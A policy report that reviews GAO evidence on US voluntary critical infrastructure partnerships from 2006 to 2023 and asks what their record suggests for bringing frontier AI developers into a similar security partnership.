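# How well voluntary critical infrastructure partnerships have worked, and what they predict for frontier AI security

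## How US voluntary infrastructure partnerships are built and how they can be judged

Critical infrastructure is the US government's term for systems whose loss would badly damage the country's security, economy or public health, such as the power grid, drinking water, banks, pipelines and telephone networks. Since 1998 the government has tried to protect them mainly through voluntary partnerships, in which the companies that run these systems meet with federal agencies and exchange information about threats. No company has to join, and the meetings produce advice and plans rather than orders.

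The US relies on voluntary partnerships because private companies own so much of its critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2006), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit arm, put the private share at about 85 percent. Later official documents are vaguer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says only that "much" of it is in private hands. Either way, the government cannot protect most of these systems by itself, and each side knows things the other doesn't. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign government is preparing to attack electric utilities, but its evidence is often classified. The utilities see the attacks in their own networks but have reason to keep quiet, because a company that admits a weakness risks lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation.

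A company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend less on security than the public would want, and a voluntary partnership has to persuade it to spend more. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan led automakers to halt production and the governor to urge residents to turn down their heating. The utility paid for its own damage, but other businesses bore their own losses.

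### The structure, from 1998 to 2013

President Bill Clinton set the pattern for these partnerships in *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). He gave each major sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking and the Energy Department for electric power, and told it to find a counterpart who could speak for the industry. A new center at the FBI would remove sources from intelligence and send warnings to infrastructure owners. Officials would also press industry to create an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a member organization that collects and distributes threat information. The ISAC was to be modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a technical body that keeps baseline statistics and has no power to regulate or prosecute. Clinton preferred market incentives and reserved regulation for "a material failure of the market".

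It was unclear from the start whether companies would cooperate. The Congressional Research Service (2001) listed the private sector's ability and willingness to share information among the plan's unresolved issues. Clinton's directive described a single information-sharing center, but industries set up their own. The banks opened theirs in October 1999, and by July 2006 eleven of the 17 sectors then listed by the government had at least one.

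Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2002, and in December 2003 President George W. Bush replaced Clinton's directive with one that required a national plan within a year. DHS took two and a half. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Infrastructure Protection Plan* (2006) gave the partnerships the form they have largely kept, with two councils for each sector:

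- A sector coordinating council is a self-organized body of companies and trade associations that speaks for the sector to the government.
- A government coordinating council brings together the federal, state and local agencies with a stake in the same sector. The lead agency chairs it, and DHS co-chairs.

The councils deal with policy. They write a security plan for the sector, set priorities and argue about who should do what. ISACs handle daily operations, such as passing on alerts and, in some sectors, helping members respond to attacks. The two sometimes overlap. In 2006, for example, the banking and information technology ISACs each held a seat on their sector's council.

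In February 2013 President Barack Obama set the list at 16 sectors, and there are still 16. The lead agencies are now called sector risk management agencies (older documents call them sector-specific agencies). DHS leads or co-leads ten sectors, mostly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
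| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

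Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, outside groups that advise an agency must generally meet in the open and publish records. Few companies would describe their weak points on those terms, so in March 2006 DHS set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). In practice, CIPAC served mainly to exempt members of the paired councils from the open-meeting rules when they met under its name. DHS closed CIPAC in March 2025 and, as CyberScoop reported, replaced it with ANCHOR-CI more than a year later. A 2002 law also keeps confidential what companies tell DHS about their vulnerabilities, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from liability when they share cyber threat data.

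### How one warning travels

The *Critical Infrastructure Threat Information Sharing Framework* (2016), which DHS and the FBI drew up with an industry working group, works through a 2014 example involving two pieces of malicious software, Havex and BlackEnergy, aimed at the computers that run industrial equipment. The people behind Havex had planted it in software installers on equipment makers' own websites, so operators who used them to update their control systems infected those systems. BlackEnergy exploited previously unknown flaws in the software that operators use to control a plant, and an intruder who gained access to it could switch equipment on and off.

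Private security firms alerted DHS's cyber operations center to Havex in mid-2014. The center's specialists in industrial control systems analyzed the software with the FBI and wrote a 47-page report for restricted distribution, with a two-page summary for executives. They also worked with the affected vendors to patch the flaws and put a detection tool on a public website.

Access to information then depended on security clearance. People with clearances could attend secret briefings, which DHS held in 13 cities for more than 1,700 of them. Everyone else relied on unclassified alerts. Agencies often produce these alerts by writing a tear line, a version of a classified report that leaves out sources and methods so that people with lower clearance or none can read it.

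For electric utilities, the next link was the Energy Department, the sector's lead agency. Its staff manually checked that none of the sector's companies were on the victim lists held by DHS and a security vendor, and sent unclassified material to members through the ISACs. The last link is a utility's own security team, which can search its network using the detection tool or indicators (technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or a file's fingerprint). If the team finds something, it can report back through the same route, but nobody can make it search or report.

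### Three tests

The first thing to judge is participation, since a partnership can do little for companies that don't take part. A membership list is weak evidence of participation. In 2006 the United States had more than 53,000 community water systems, while the water sector's council consisted of national associations and a handful of local utilities. Such a council may represent its sector fairly and still reach few of the people who operate water systems. Better evidence would compare members with a full list of owners, weighted by how much depends on each, and track them over several years to see who leaves. The Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive data of this kind for the sector councils. Failure is sometimes clear without such data. The food industry's ISAC opened in 2002 and closed in 2008 because too few companies used it.

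The second test is what useful information flows in each direction. The working group behind the 2016 framework wanted shared information to be accurate, relevant, timely and actionable. An evaluator can measure these qualities by checking when the agency and the utility each learned of a threat, whether the utility had already heard about it from a security vendor, and whether anyone changed a setting or blocked an address as a result. Information flowing from companies to government needs to be assessed separately, because companies have more incentive to receive information than to share it. They join for threat information, national-level analysis they could not afford themselves, and the chance to talk to officials outside a regulatory setting, all of which they can get without sharing anything. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development warned of this free-riding in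 2019, and added that owners may withhold information for fear of having to pay for repairs once others know of a weakness.

The hardest and most important test is security gain, meaning whether attacks or losses fall because the partnership exists. Evidence of this would include fewer successful intrusions, faster discovery, quicker repair and smaller losses, provided that comparable companies outside the partnership did worse over the same period. Intermediate measures are easier to get. For example, CISA scans companies' systems for known flaws on request, so it could in principle record how many days pass between an alert and a fix.

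Most of the published numbers meet none of these standards because they count activity, such as meetings held, members enrolled and reports sent. In the Havex case, the figures of 13 cities and 1,700 people measure DHS's effort but not how many utilities searched their networks or removed an intruder. The CISA framework acknowledges that the full extent of the break-ins remained unknown. Even a result that looks like an outcome can be ambiguous. The ISAC for state and local governments loaded signatures for both programs into its monitoring system and had no confirmed hits, which could mean that its members' networks were clean or that the signatures missed something.

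Activity counts can show that a partnership has failed far more easily than they can show that it has worked. A body that never meets will not prevent anything, and a sharp fall in membership is a bad sign.

The Clinton White House started with a target outcome. Its directive gave the country five years to make any disruption of critical functions "brief, infrequent, manageable, geographically isolated" and minimally harmful. The 2006 plan included a section on measuring effectiveness.

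### Why outcomes are hard to attribute

If members of an ISAC suffer fewer break-ins than other companies in their industry, the ISAC may be the reason, but companies with capable security staff are also the most likely to join, and they would have done better anyway. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the biggest factor in a company's spending on risk reduction was its own cost-benefit analysis, which suggests that members would have spent much of the same money without joining.

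Whole sectors self-select in the same way. Ten of the 17 sectors had formed at least one council before DHS drafted its plan, and banking, which had dealt with its regulators for decades, was among the earliest. If banks later turn out to be safer than hospitals, the councils may explain little of the difference.

Intruders also hide their attacks to keep their access, and some victims hide them to avoid publicity. The Havex and BlackEnergy campaigns began in early 2011, more than three years before anyone identified them. Any count of intrusions in that period would have been too low. A partnership that improves detection will raise the count, so a rise in reported incidents can mean either that security is getting worse or that the partnership is finding more of the attacks.

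The partnerships also lack a comparison group. By August 2006 every sector had a government council, so no sector could serve as a control. Within a sector, alerts posted on a public website help members and non-members alike, which makes the effect of membership harder to measure. After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration imposed binding requirements on pipeline operators it had previously worked with on a voluntary basis, so any later improvement could come from either the partnership or the requirements. A fair comparison would need something like a waiting list, with similar companies applying together and some entering a year later. Security agencies would understandably be reluctant to withhold warnings for a study, but they could stagger less urgent services such as assessments and training.

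### Who does the judging

GAO has done more of this work than anyone. It can examine agencies' records and question their officials, so it is good at finding missed deadlines and missing data. In 2014 it told Congress that DHS did not systematically record why companies accepted or refused its security surveys, or whether the companies made improvements afterwards. GAO learns less about the companies themselves. For its 2006 review, it interviewed agency officials and the leaders of the sector councils, but did not include companies that had stayed out. Its finding that most councils were broadly representative therefore rests largely on the leaders' own accounts, and GAO noted that they did not necessarily speak for every member.

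Inspectors general audit a single department from within and can examine its files line by line. In 2006, the DHS inspector general examined the department's database of important assets, which had grown from 160 entries to 77,069 in three years and included petting zoos and water parks. That kind of audit can expose a bad list, but it covers only the department, so it cannot establish whether a utility is any safer.

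The Congressional Research Service reviews other people's research and seldom gathers its own data, so its 2026 finding that "rigorous empirical analyses" of these partnerships are scarce is evidence mainly about the state of the literature. Academics are freer to ask companies awkward questions, but they rarely see classified reporting. The exemption that let companies speak candidly under CIPAC also removed the public record that outsiders might have used to judge the talks.

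### Why frontier AI developers are now candidates

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in much the same position as utilities and banks were in 1998. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies that lack national security expertise, while the government was trying to catch up. It expected the developers' existing voluntary commitments to share information to prove insufficient as they have more to lose from being open.

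Frontier models also matter to everyone else's security. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses frontier models to find software flaws and pass fixes to defenders in government and industry (S&P Global, 2026). Proposals from around the same time would add AI to the sector system. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) would make AI data centers the 17th sector, under CISA. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also include the models, their developers and the chip supply. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, who expects the government to cover frontier models at some point, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also expects agencies to fight over who leads.

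ARI built its case on four criteria that CISA had proposed for any new sector. These are that the candidate is a coherent group of systems, that its disruption would be debilitating, that existing rules leave its risks poorly managed, and that it would gain from the coordination that designation brings. The best available evidence on the last criterion is how existing partnerships have performed.

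## GAO's first reviews of the sector councils, 2006 to 2010

GAO first reviewed the sector councils in October 2006, four months after DHS issued the national plan that set out their structure. It reviewed them again in July 2007, after the sectors had written their own plans. In July 2010 it asked companies and agencies what they expected from each other and what they were getting. The first two reviews deal mostly with participation and the third with information sharing. GAO did not try to measure improvements in security in any of the three.

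### 2006: which sectors had organized

Members of Congress wanted to know how much progress DHS had made on a strategy for protecting infrastructure. GAO narrowed the question to which sectors had formed councils, what had helped or hindered the councils, and how each sector was progressing with its sector-specific plan, which would set out how the sector would identify its most important assets and assess the risks to them. Between October 2005 and August 2006, GAO interviewed representatives of the lead agencies for all 17 sectors, the leaders of 14 private councils and a representative of the railroads' council.

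By August 2006, every sector that needed a private council had one except transportation. Government facilities and national monuments did not need one because they had no private owners. The Transportation Security Administration attributed the delay in transportation to the variety of businesses involved, from airlines to trucking, and was first helping each branch set up its own council.

The councils that did exist were doing very different things. Both of banking's councils had existed since mid-2002, and they were working out how to test whether the financial system could keep running after a disaster. The government council for commercial facilities, a sector that includes stadiums, casinos and office buildings, was still agreeing on a charter and learning what mattered to the industry. The defense industry's private council had only just formed.

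GAO attributed the uneven progress to the characteristics of the sectors. Its interviews brought out four:

- **Uniformity.** Nuclear operators run similar businesses. Health care included more than 6,500 hospitals, 492,000 outpatient facilities and nearly 70,000 nursing and residential homes, and its council ranged from drug makers to funeral directors.
- **Earlier cooperation.** Telephone companies, power suppliers and information technology firms had worked together for years to keep services running through disruptions. The owners of stadiums and casinos had never acted as a sector before DHS made them one.
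- **Regulation.** Banks and nuclear operators were used to dealing with federal officials and already knew the people involved.
- **Economic stake.** The ten sectors that had organized before DHS drafted its plan said they had recognized risks that could cost their industries money. By contrast, a health department official said most members of the health sector had few strong incentives to work together on protection.

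These characteristics overlap too much for 17 sectors to show which one matters. The nuclear industry was uniform, regulated and used to cooperating, and any of these traits could equally explain its quick progress. GAO also relied on representatives' accounts of what had helped, and did not test them against other evidence. The role of regulation complicates the case for voluntary partnerships, because some of the trust that helped the best-organized sectors came from years of compulsory supervision. An industry without a federal regulator would not have that advantage.

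Representatives of 13 government councils and five private ones also said they were helped by contractors whom DHS paid to plan meetings, take minutes and draft governance documents. Three such contracts cost about $13 million between January 2004 and the end of 2006, and DHS paid a consulting firm another $11.2 million to help with the national plan and the sector plans. A council's existence therefore reflects DHS's spending as well as the industry's willingness to organize.

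The private councils' most common complaint was difficulty establishing a partnership with DHS, which eight of their 15 representatives reported, compared with three of the 17 government representatives. The private representatives described high staff turnover, poor communication, shifting priorities and officials who did not understand their industry. A DHS director replied that turnover should not have affected the formation of councils, since the department's guidance stayed the same. The director accepted that turnover could damage the partnerships later, because they would depend on trust between individuals.

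Six government and five private representatives said companies were reluctant to reveal their weaknesses. They feared lawsuits and worried that competitors would see the information. DHS already ran the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program to keep such material confidential, but GAO had found in April 2006 that few companies used it. DHS had not convinced them that it would protect what they submitted, or shown them what they would gain. CIPAC, the exemption from open-meeting rules, was only five months old when GAO finished its interviews, and GAO considered it too soon to judge. GAO's charts show that seven government councils and three private ones reported neither of these problems nor a lack of earlier relationships.

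#### The late national plan

While the sectors waited for the national plan, which came 18 months late, DHS kept changing its instructions for the sector plans. It issued guidance in April 2004, revised it a year later and required an additional chapter in 2006. The dams, emergency services and information technology sectors had to rework their drafts substantially. Representatives of six government councils and six private ones said the lack of a final national plan had delayed them, and three sectors stopped revising their drafts until they saw it.

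Some of the delay came from consulting industry. Telecommunications companies, among others, argued that protecting every asset against every threat was impossible and that the plan should put more weight on quick recovery, and DHS made that change. But the delay left little time for the weaker sectors, which had to submit their plans by the end of December 2006. The chemical and nuclear plans were nearly complete that summer, while commercial facilities had only an outline in May. Transportation officials had drafted an overall plan but had not yet shown it to the industry.

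GAO made no new recommendations, because DHS had not finished carrying out the old ones. In May 2005, for example, GAO had asked DHS to set performance measures and milestones for its main cybersecurity responsibilities. DHS disagreed, but later acknowledged the need for such measures in its cybersecurity strategy.

### 2007: what the sector plans contained

DHS released all 17 sector plans in May 2007. GAO had obtained drafts of nine, which it later told the Senate it had chosen to cover sectors that varied in age and diversity. It asked whether the plans met DHS's requirements, whether the councils found them valuable, and what was helping or hindering the councils. It interviewed representatives of all 32 councils, 17 government and 15 private.

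GAO checked each plan against 40 questions drawn from DHS's guidance. For example, it asked whether the plan described how the sector would rank its assets and whether it called for measures of results. These questions tested only whether a sector had described a process, so a plan could have satisfied all 40 before anyone had inspected a facility.

The nine plans generally met the requirements, but eight of them described no incentives for owners to assess their own risks. That is a serious omission in a voluntary system, since many owners had no regulator to require these assessments. Three plans did not identify the sector's main protective programs. DHS had asked for plans to cover physical, human and computer assets, but only the water plan covered all three. The communications plan left out people, and the monuments plan treated computers as marginal on the grounds that a monument can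 stay open without them.

DHS officials told GAO that the plans were a first step and not a record of existing protection. GAO could not tell from the plans how far any sector had got in identifying or protecting its important assets. It also doubted that DHS could use such uneven plans to find gaps between sectors, which was one of the main reasons for collecting them.

#### A divided verdict from the councils

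Ten of the 32 representatives said the plans were useful to their sector, eight disagreed, and the other 14 gave no view. The 32 included both agency officials and industry leaders, so the count does not measure what companies thought.

Those who liked the plans mostly valued the process of writing them. The government facilities representative said the process had connected previously separate security efforts. An energy representative said the plan gave the sector a common language and drew attention to its dependence on other industries. DHS officials agreed that the main benefit was the relationships people formed while writing the plans.

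Representatives of rail, shipping and aviation objected that the government had written the transportation plan without the industry's full participation, while nuclear and water representatives said a new plan added nothing because their sectors had been doing this work for so long. Experience therefore seems to have made a good plan easier to write but sometimes less valuable. With more than two million farms, a million restaurants and 150,000 meat processing plants, the food and agriculture sector could not agree on one document and submitted two.

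Some representatives also complained about how DHS handled the drafts. Eleven said the review took too long, with some waiting five months for approval. Eight of the 11 said DHS had given them only days to answer its comments. A water representative said the short deadline made the sector question whether DHS valued its members as partners. DHS officials conceded both problems and attributed them to the volume of work and to lead agencies that were still learning to treat companies as equals. Eight other representatives said the review had worked well.

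#### What helped and hindered the councils

Nine representatives said existing relationships had helped them set up and maintain their councils. This supports the 2006 finding, though the evidence comes from many of the same offices. Two said the councils had improved relationships. Several said CIPAC had made it easier for companies to talk to officials, which was the first sign that the exemption was having its intended effect.

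The problems they reported bear directly on participation:

- **Recruiting and keeping members.** Seven private councils found this difficult. Banking representatives said the time involved kept smaller firms away.
- **Attendance by officials.** Information technology representatives said some government members had too many other duties to engage in joint meetings, which made it harder to persuade companies that their own time was well spent.
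- **State and local involvement.** Five sectors struggled to get these governments to take part, partly because nobody paid for their representatives to travel.
- **Staff turnover at DHS.** Six private councils worried that good relationships would end when particular officials left.

Eleven of the 32 representatives still had trouble sharing information between government and industry. Six had doubts about DHS's main tools for sharing it: the confidentiality program and the Homeland Security Information Network, a website for exchanging alerts and documents. DHS had encouraged the sectors to use the network, but its officials admitted that the network lacked promised features, including the level of security some sectors expected. The officials were already looking for an alternative.

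GAO again made no new recommendations but repeated its earlier advice that DHS should define what information it needed from companies and explain how DHS would use it.

In September 2009, GAO reviewed the plans again and found that the lead agencies still had not updated them to fully meet DHS's cybersecurity criteria. It concluded that the planning process had not been effective and recommended that DHS consider whether to keep it. DHS agreed and kept the process, with revised plans due in 2010.

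### 2010: what companies expected and what they received

GAO's July 2010 report moved from how the councils were organized to what their members got out of them. It covered only cybersecurity in five sectors that depend heavily on computers: banking, communications, the defense industry, energy and information technology. GAO surveyed 56 private sector representatives, who rated 15 services that the federal government might provide. The table shows the percentage who expected each service to a "great or moderate" extent, the percentage who said they received it to that extent, and the difference in percentage points.

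| Service | Expected (%) | Received (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely and actionable cyber threat information | 98 | 27 | 71 |
| Timely and actionable cyber alerts | 96 | 27 | 69 |
| Access to actionable classified or sensitive information | 87 | 16 | 71 |
| Secure way to share information | 78 | 21 | 57 |
| Security clearances | 74 | 33 | 41 |
| Quick response to recommendations for improving the partnership | 69 | 10 | 59 |
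| Taking part in exercises and getting the results | 59 | 18 | 41 |
| Collaboration with international organizations | 49 | 5 | 44 |
| Development of exercise plans | 44 | 34 | 10 |
| Technical expertise | 35 | 9 | 26 |
| Training and workforce development | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Help with vulnerability assessments | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Policy expertise | 29 | 25 | 4 |
| Financial support | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Penetration testing of networks | 25 | 7 | 18 |

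The government fell furthest short on sharing information, which companies wanted most. It came closest to meeting expectations on policy expertise and planning exercises, neither of which requires an agency to reveal what it knows about an attacker. Few respondents expected money or hands-on testing, so these added little to their disappointment.

In interviews, officials from the ISACs said federal warnings were not tailored to their sectors and did not explain attackers' techniques well enough for members to know what to do. Others complained that there were too many websites and agencies. One council official said it was not uncommon to work with six groups that were doing almost the same thing and were not always aware of each other.

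#### How far to trust the survey

The survey was small, with an average of about 11 people per sector. If everyone answered every question, the 27 percent who received timely threat information were about 15 people. GAO stated that the results could not be generalized, and DHS objected to phrases in the draft that seemed to apply to the private sector as a whole.

Leaders of the councils, ISACs and similar bodies recruited the respondents themselves, to protect their members' identities. GAO reported how many people answered but not how many were invited. Leaders probably approached their more active members, who would tend to be better served than a small utility that never attended a meeting. If so, the results make the government look better than it was. But people with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply, and the report doesn't show which effect was larger.

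Council insiders also had their own interests. The Internet Security Alliance, for example, was an industry group with seats on both the information technology and telecommunications councils in 2006. Its *Improving our Nations Cybersecurity through the Public Private Partnership* (2011) defended the voluntary model against government mandates and argued for implementing it more fully. Someone with that view could easily criticize federal agencies for sharing too little, because the remedy would be a better partnership, not regulation. They would have less reason to report that companies were ignoring good warnings.

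DHS and GAO also disagreed about what the first column measures. DHS said the survey had asked about "needs", which are not the same as expectations. GAO replied that it had asked about both and kept them separate. Some of the other 73 percent may also have received useful warnings, since someone who received them only occasionally would probably not have counted as receiving them to a great or moderate extent.

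The survey's biggest limitation is that it recorded opinions about a service, and GAO did not follow any alerts to see how timely or useful they were. Even so, a gap of around 70 points among people active in the partnership is hard to attribute to sampling chance. It is good evidence that many insiders were dissatisfied with federal information, though it doesn't show how many attacks better information would have stopped.

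#### Why agencies withheld information

Federal officials gave several reasons for the shortfall. US-CERT, the DHS team that issued cyber warnings, could not favor one company over another, which made it difficult to formally share specific information with the company under attack. Its warnings also had to be accurate, so each went through a strict review, and removing classified or law enforcement material could add days. One industry official told GAO that members expected a response within minutes.

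Too few company staff held the clearances needed to see classified material. Officials also feared that a corporation might spread sensitive information around the world. The Energy Department was more willing to share, which its officials attributed to their long relationship with the industry and the type of information involved.

Part of the problem was that agencies did not know what companies needed. Companies wanted warnings that named the technology at risk or the likely target, but they often got the same broad alerts that went to every other sector. GAO had raised a similar problem in 2006 and 2007, when it urged DHS to define what it needed from companies.

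DHS also argued in its written reply that classified information is generally not actionable, because it mostly concerns who is behind an attack, whereas defenders need to know what is happening and how. One industry official partly agreed, telling GAO that classified information was not valuable because recipients could not share it. If they are right, the 71-point gap on classified information overstates what companies were losing in practice, though the gap on ordinary threat information is harder to dismiss.

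#### What agencies expected of companies

GAO asked similar questions of the government councils for the same five sectors. The table shows how many of the five councils expected each contribution from companies to a great or moderate extent, and how many received it to that extent.

| Contribution from companies | Councils expecting it | Councils receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to carry out plans and recommendations | 5 | 4 |
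| Timely and actionable cyber threat information | 5 | 4 |
| Appropriate staff and resources | 5 | 2 |
| Timely and actionable cyber alerts | 4 | 4 |
| Technical expertise | 4 | 4 |
| Taking part in and planning exercises | 4 | 3 |
| Quick response to recommendations for improving the partnership | 4 | 4 |
| Collaboration with international organizations | 3 | 1 |
| Permission to assess vulnerabilities | 2 | 0 |
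| Permission to test networks by trying to break in | 1 | 0 |

The agencies were much more satisfied than the companies. This is surprising if, as the free-riding argument predicts, companies join mainly to receive information and give little back. But agencies cannot easily know what companies withhold, and the officials who gave the ratings were partly responsible for making the partnership work. Federal officials also told GAO that the information they received was limited in depth and detail. None of the five councils reported much access to companies' own systems, which would have let outsiders check the companies' claims.

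Companies still feared disclosure, and security firms worried that the government would pass their findings to competitors. DHS officials said some companies refused the terms for sharing information even when agencies offered special protections and removed identifying details.

Ratings varied widely by sector. The communications council said companies were providing eight of the ten contributions to a great or moderate extent. The information technology council said companies were providing only one to that extent, technical expertise, and reported little or no commitment to carrying out plans. Matt Hayden, the former DHS official, suggested that the existing information technology sector might take in frontier AI models.

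#### The recommendations and what became of them

GAO recommended that DHS and the White House cybersecurity coordinator focus on the services that companies wanted most. It also asked them to build up a DHS operations center, opened in October 2009, as the central point for sharing cyber information. DHS agreed, and the coordinator did not comment.

Under a pilot program that started in December 2009, the government had already given the banking ISAC 494 reports and other products and received 135 in return. DHS officials said these included sensitive information that the two sides had not shared before. The counts do not measure whether any bank found the material useful.

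GAO later marked both recommendations as implemented. It cited a program for sharing threat data in near-real time, more than 1,300 secret-level clearances for people in the private sector, and at least 16 organizations working with the operations center full-time or part-time. These were real changes in areas where companies had complained. But GAO's explanation does not mention repeating the survey, the most direct way to find out whether more than 27 percent were now getting the information they wanted.

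## Whether anyone has measured security gains from the sector partnerships

Starting in 2015, GAO also asked the lead agencies whether cybersecurity in their sectors was improving, and most could not tell. A few agencies have since produced figures that suggest improvement among companies that accepted federal help, but none of the figures compares those companies with similar ones that went without it.

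### The 2015 review

In November 2015 GAO reported on eight lead agencies and 15 of the 16 sectors, leaving out government facilities. Three agencies had metrics for one sector each, and the other 12 sectors had none.

| Sector | What the lead agency tracked |
|---|---|
| Defense industrial base | Cyber incidents that companies reported or blocked; companies' progress on the sector plan; the number of threat reports sent to cleared companies, and how promptly they went out |
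| Energy | Companies' progress toward milestones in an industry roadmap; a self-assessment of how mature a company's security was |
| Health care and public health | Subscribers to security alerts; breaches of health information |

Most of these measures are counts of activity or companies' opinions of themselves. The Energy Department did not collect the results of the self-assessments. Counts of incidents and breaches come closer to measuring outcomes, but the breach figures existed only because a federal law requires health care organizations to report breaches to the government. Those figures cover exposed patient records rather than disruptions to hospitals, and they don't distinguish organizations that used the partnership from those that did not.

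GAO compared the agencies' work with nine steps in the 2013 national plan, such as sharing information and training staff, and found that the agencies had taken most of them. The step they most often omitted was identifying incentives for companies to invest in cybersecurity, which the lead agencies had not done in 12 of the 15 sectors.

### Counting users of the NIST framework

In its next reviews, GAO asked a simpler question about how many companies followed the government's basic security guidance. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published this guidance, the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, in February 2014. The framework divides security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and then into 108 specific results. For example, one result is that a company analyzes suspicious events to learn the attacker's targets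 and methods.

A company can adopt the framework and still suffer a break-in, so adoption is only an intermediate measure. But an agency that doesn't know how many companies have adopted it is unlikely to know whether the framework helped. In December 2015 GAO found that DHS had no way to tell whether its promotion of the framework was working, and three more reviews followed.

| Review | What the lead agencies knew |
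|---|---|
| February 2018 | No agency had measured adoption in its sector, and none of the 16 sector councils had measured it either |
| February 2020 | Two of the nine agencies had a method for determining adoption, two had started on one and five had none |
| February 2022 | Agencies had determined adoption among some organizations in three of the 16 sectors, and had identified improvements in two |

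The sector councils could not fill the gap because, as GAO noted in 2018, they generally do not ask companies what they have done. For the 2020 review, GAO interviewed 12 organizations from six sectors. All 12 used the framework at least partly and described benefits, such as a better understanding of their risks. Because GAO chose the organizations and interviewed so few, the interviews are evidence that the framework can help, but not of how often it does.

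By 2022, only the defense, government facilities and water sectors had data on adoption of the framework, and the government could impose requirements in the first two. The Defense Department's evidence was that about 95 percent of its contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring security measures that correspond to the framework. This is weak evidence because contractors may not have complied, and the department's inspector general had found in 2019 that officials did not consistently track whether they did. In government facilities, a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use the framework and report on their risks. Based on those reports, the White House budget office and DHS rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk. Only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got its data from voluntary participants. It offered water utilities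 free technical assessments and found that 146 of the 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework.

Other agencies tried surveys. CISA got responses from 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of which used the framework. Some also belonged to other sectors, but none of the eight sectors that DHS leads alone had more than 40 respondents. Each of those sectors contains thousands of businesses. The Agriculture Department wrote to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few answers to use. The Transportation Department got 857 responses.

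### Why agencies could not get the data

In 2022 eight of the nine lead agencies told GAO that they could not get useful information about improvements because the framework was voluntary and no company had to supply it. Officials had described companies' reluctance in more detail in 2015. Transportation officials said companies feared that their answers would lead to regulation. According to the food and agriculture sector plan, companies might find reporting a burden and doubt that the government would keep the data safe. EPA said it lacked legal authority to collect the information and had to work through the water industry's associations.

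The Treasury's difficulty is more surprising, because banks already answer to several regulators. But GAO explained in 2023 that companies' dealings with a lead agency remain voluntary even in regulated sectors. Treasury officials said they could not compel banks to answer questions about the framework. Some firms also wanted a legal assurance that the department would not share what they told it. The officials feared that further requests might look like another layer of regulation and damage trust, in which case trying hard to measure a partnership could weaken it.

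That fear is plausible, but the transportation survey and EPA's assessments suggest that agencies can learn a good deal from volunteers if the agencies make an effort. GAO accepted that the lack of authority was an obstacle but still thought the Treasury should try.

Five of the nine agencies also raised the attribution problem. Energy Department officials pointed out that if a company installs a security tool to meet the framework's standards and the tool stops an attack, the company cannot tell whether to credit the framework or the tool.

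### The best figures so far

EPA's assessments produced the clearest before-and-after numbers. The 146 utilities reported carrying out 38 percent of the framework's activities at first and 50 percent after two follow-up assessments. GAO attributed this improvement partly to the framework. But the utilities were describing their own practices, and those willing to complete three assessments were probably more committed than most. They were also a tiny part of the water sector.

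The Defense Department reported a 42 percent average improvement in security practices among companies that chose to go through its resilience analysis more than once.

CISA scans volunteers' networks for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited elsewhere, so its figures don't depend on what companies say about themselves. The average number of these flaws per organization fell between April 2022 and June 2023. This is the nearest thing to a measured security gain in GAO's reviews, since fewer open flaws should mean fewer ways in for an attacker. But companies outside the program may have improved just as much, because software vendors issue fixes to everyone. The average could also have fallen because organizations with fewer flaws joined during the period.

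### The 2023 reviews

A law passed in January 2021 gave the lead agencies new duties, including assessing risks in their sectors. When GAO checked on progress in February 2023, officials for 11 of the 16 sectors said voluntary participation made their work harder. Only EPA, for the water sector, said it tracked whether its efforts were effective, though agencies for nine other sectors collected some feedback from companies.

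Officials for ten sectors were waiting for guidance from CISA before carrying out some of their new duties. CISA planned to replace the 2013 national plan with one that included measures of effectiveness, but it had no date for the new plan because the White House was still reviewing the underlying policy. A template for the sector plans would follow three to six months after the national plan, and the sector plans would take about another year. CISA said it had not set a timetable for its support because it had prioritized defining its own role. GAO recommended that CISA set milestones, and DHS agreed.

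In September 2023 GAO examined how 14 federal agencies shared cyber threat information with infrastructure owners and counted 11 methods, all of which CISA used. All 14 agencies gave briefings and issued alerts or similar products, and nine worked through ISACs. Seven ran services for reporting incidents, and six used working groups or councils. The other methods, used by one to three agencies each, were collaboration centers, intrusion detection systems, malware analysis, help during incidents, automated sharing of indicators and a public list of exploited flaws.

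GAO also interviewed seven outside bodies that share threat information. The table shows how many organizations named each of the six most common obstacles.

| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Late sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Limited voluntary sharing | 9 | 0 |
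| Information that recipients could not act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

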